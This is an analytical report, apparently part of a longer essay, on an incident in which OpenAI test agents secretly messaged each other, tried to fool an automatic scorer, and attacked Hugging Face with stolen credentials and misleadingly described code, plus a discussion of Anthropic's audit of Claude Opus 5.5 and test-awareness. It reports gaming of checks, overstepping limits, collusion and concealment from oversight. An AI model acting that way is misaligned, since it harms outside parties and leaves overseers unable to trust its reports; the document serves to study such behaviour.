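OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked for every exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the codes. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the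 codes they had worked out. Not knowing this, they spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

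These figures describe the agents' immediate aims, which could serve different values. An agent might want to know how the scorer works because it cares about a high score, about finishing its task, or about the other agents' success. Telling it that nobody would record a score might distinguish the first two motives, since only an agent that cared about finishing would have a reason to continue.

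Wanting a high score is also different from wanting reward. These runs were tests, and unless OpenAI was also training the model on them, passing would have brought no reward. The agents may have been following a habit that earlier reward had produced, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### Loyalty to other agents

The agents treated each other much better than they treated Hugging Face. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, to learn something about the scorer. One agent set up a script to report to the others after the agent had shut down. It noted in its reasoning that it would never see the result, and called the act altruistic.

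This looks a little like the secret favor for the aunt, in which a learner gives something up for somebody and gets nothing back, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen a code obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent removed its own reporting script just before submitting because it decided the information was not worth risking its score.

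Training could also explain the cooperation. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to work with other agents in some settings, so they may have treated a request from another agent as an instruction. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorized message boards during training from May onward. If sharing tricks there helped agents pass their exercises, reward would have reinforced the sharing, whether or not any agent cared about the others.

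Even if the agents' loyalty was real, it was loyalty to near-copies with the same problem. People also make sacrifices for their own side while harming outsiders, so the agents' conduct could be humanlike without being compassionate. An observer who saw only how they treated each other would have judged them far too favorably.

### Knowing it was out of bounds

The agents often recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned as a person under pressure might: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

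A few agents limited what they did for moral reasons. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents about emailing the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The agents could apply ordinary moral concepts and sometimes acted on them. But of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

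A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. The agents did not seem especially interested in deceiving people either, and nearly all their attempts at concealment targeted automatic checks. Greenblatt's example, which is representative of the worst cases the investigators found, is an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

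They also tried to disguise their actions much more than their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. METR suggests that this may come from training, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize what models write in their reasoning. If so, the agents had learned to hide only what affects a score. That would fit Byrnes's prediction that a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. But METR isn't sure of the cause, and the agents may have gotten the idea from the paper about ExploitGym.

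### Limits of the incident as evidence

This setting was very unusual because some exercises were impossible to pass without cheating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's records cover only those that used the message board. The records therefore cannot show how often agents cheat in general, or how many gave up on an impossible exercise.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had some of its safeguards switched off for the test. The incident is therefore mostly evidence about a research model rather than the assistants people use.

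The investigators could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze them. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Its analysis may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

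OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also says that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its decisions about the text.

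The most important missing information about the role of reward is how the model was trained. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behavior arose, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behavior can be traced to particular rounds of reinforcement learning. Earlier experiments showed that rewarding a model for cheating at programming can make it behave badly elsewhere. Without the training history, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether something similar happened here, or whether a model with less reward training would have behaved better on the same impossible exercises.

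### The audit of Claude Opus 5.5

A more encouraging result came two months after the attack, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had achieved the company's best scores so far on an automated audit of its behavior. The model was much less likely than other recent Claude models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents, the conditions that matter most after the Hugging Face attack. The audit covers about 2,000 scenarios, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the model did better than its recent predecessors on nearly every measure.

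The result counts against the simplest version of the pessimistic forecast, that each more capable model will behave worse than the last. It is much weaker evidence that rewarding success is harmless. Developers train models both to behave well and to succeed, so a better score may mean that training for good behavior has improved faster than training for success has done damage. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to hold one kind of training constant and vary the other.

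Other results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model are mixed. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, it helped with legitimate and borderline security work more often than any other model tested, but refused malicious requests least often. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled requests about surveillance and influence campaigns worse. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low.

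A model can become better at staying within its instructions while becoming less likely to refuse a harmful instruction. Both changes could come from a stronger tendency to do what the user asks, with no change in how much the model cares about anyone else. An audit that mainly scored whether models stay within their instructions would rate this as an improvement.

The size of the audit also limits what it can rule out. Even if a model behaved perfectly in 2,000 independent scenarios, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as 0.15 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or 1,500 cases in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

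A model may behave differently in tests than in real work if it can tell them apart. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of test scenarios and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it believes are real. An audit would then find misconduct in 0.5 percent of scenarios, a tenth of the rate in real work. A critic of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, argued that Anthropic had underestimated this problem. The critic also objected that most of the models used to judge its behavior came from its own family and might share its blind spots.

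The Hugging Face agents show that recognizing a test doesn't always lead to good behavior. They had recognized that they were in a benchmark and read about how it worked, and they used that information to try to fool the scorer. A model that aims for a high score will behave well in a test only if it predicts that the scorer checks for good behavior.

The headline scores come from an audit that Anthropic designed itself, and the company has a commercial interest in a good result. It says that outside evaluators, including METR, also tested the model before release, which lessens this concern somewhat, but it acknowledges that its testing has limits.

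### No sympathy among the rewards

None of these observations tests a machine with humanlike drives. Developers rewarded the models for completing tasks and for answers that people or other AI systems judged to be good. Ratings from people are the closest of these rewards to a human drive, since another person's approval also triggers Approval Reward. But a model receives a rating only after it finishes an answer, and usually only during training, whereas a person can feel someone else's approval or disapproval just by imagining it.

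An agent with a working copy of Sympathy Reward might have felt something like a pang at the thought of the engineers who would have to repair Hugging Face's systems. That could have made it stop, or it might only have led it to avoid thinking about them. The incident is not evidence for either outcome, because no published account suggests that the agents had such a drive. One would expect a learner without sympathy to be as indifferent to outsiders as these agents were, but a learner with sympathy might also be if it never thought about the people affected.

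The agents also lacked bodily needs. A person stuck on an impossible exercise gets hungry, tired and bored, which are all reasons to stop. As far as outsiders know, nothing comparable drew the agents away from the exercise. They could continue until their budget ran out, and some worked for days.

The good conduct is just as hard to connect to drives. A coding agent that leaves a test alone may be copying conscientious programmers, or it may have learned that evaluators penalize editing tests. The agents that helped each other seem to have done so without any social drive, much as the artificial fish joined a shoal with only a reward for curiosity. Human text and reward for success can evidently produce cooperation, and even something like self-sacrifice. In July they produced little concern for anyone outside the group, and a sympathy drive would have to add that concern.
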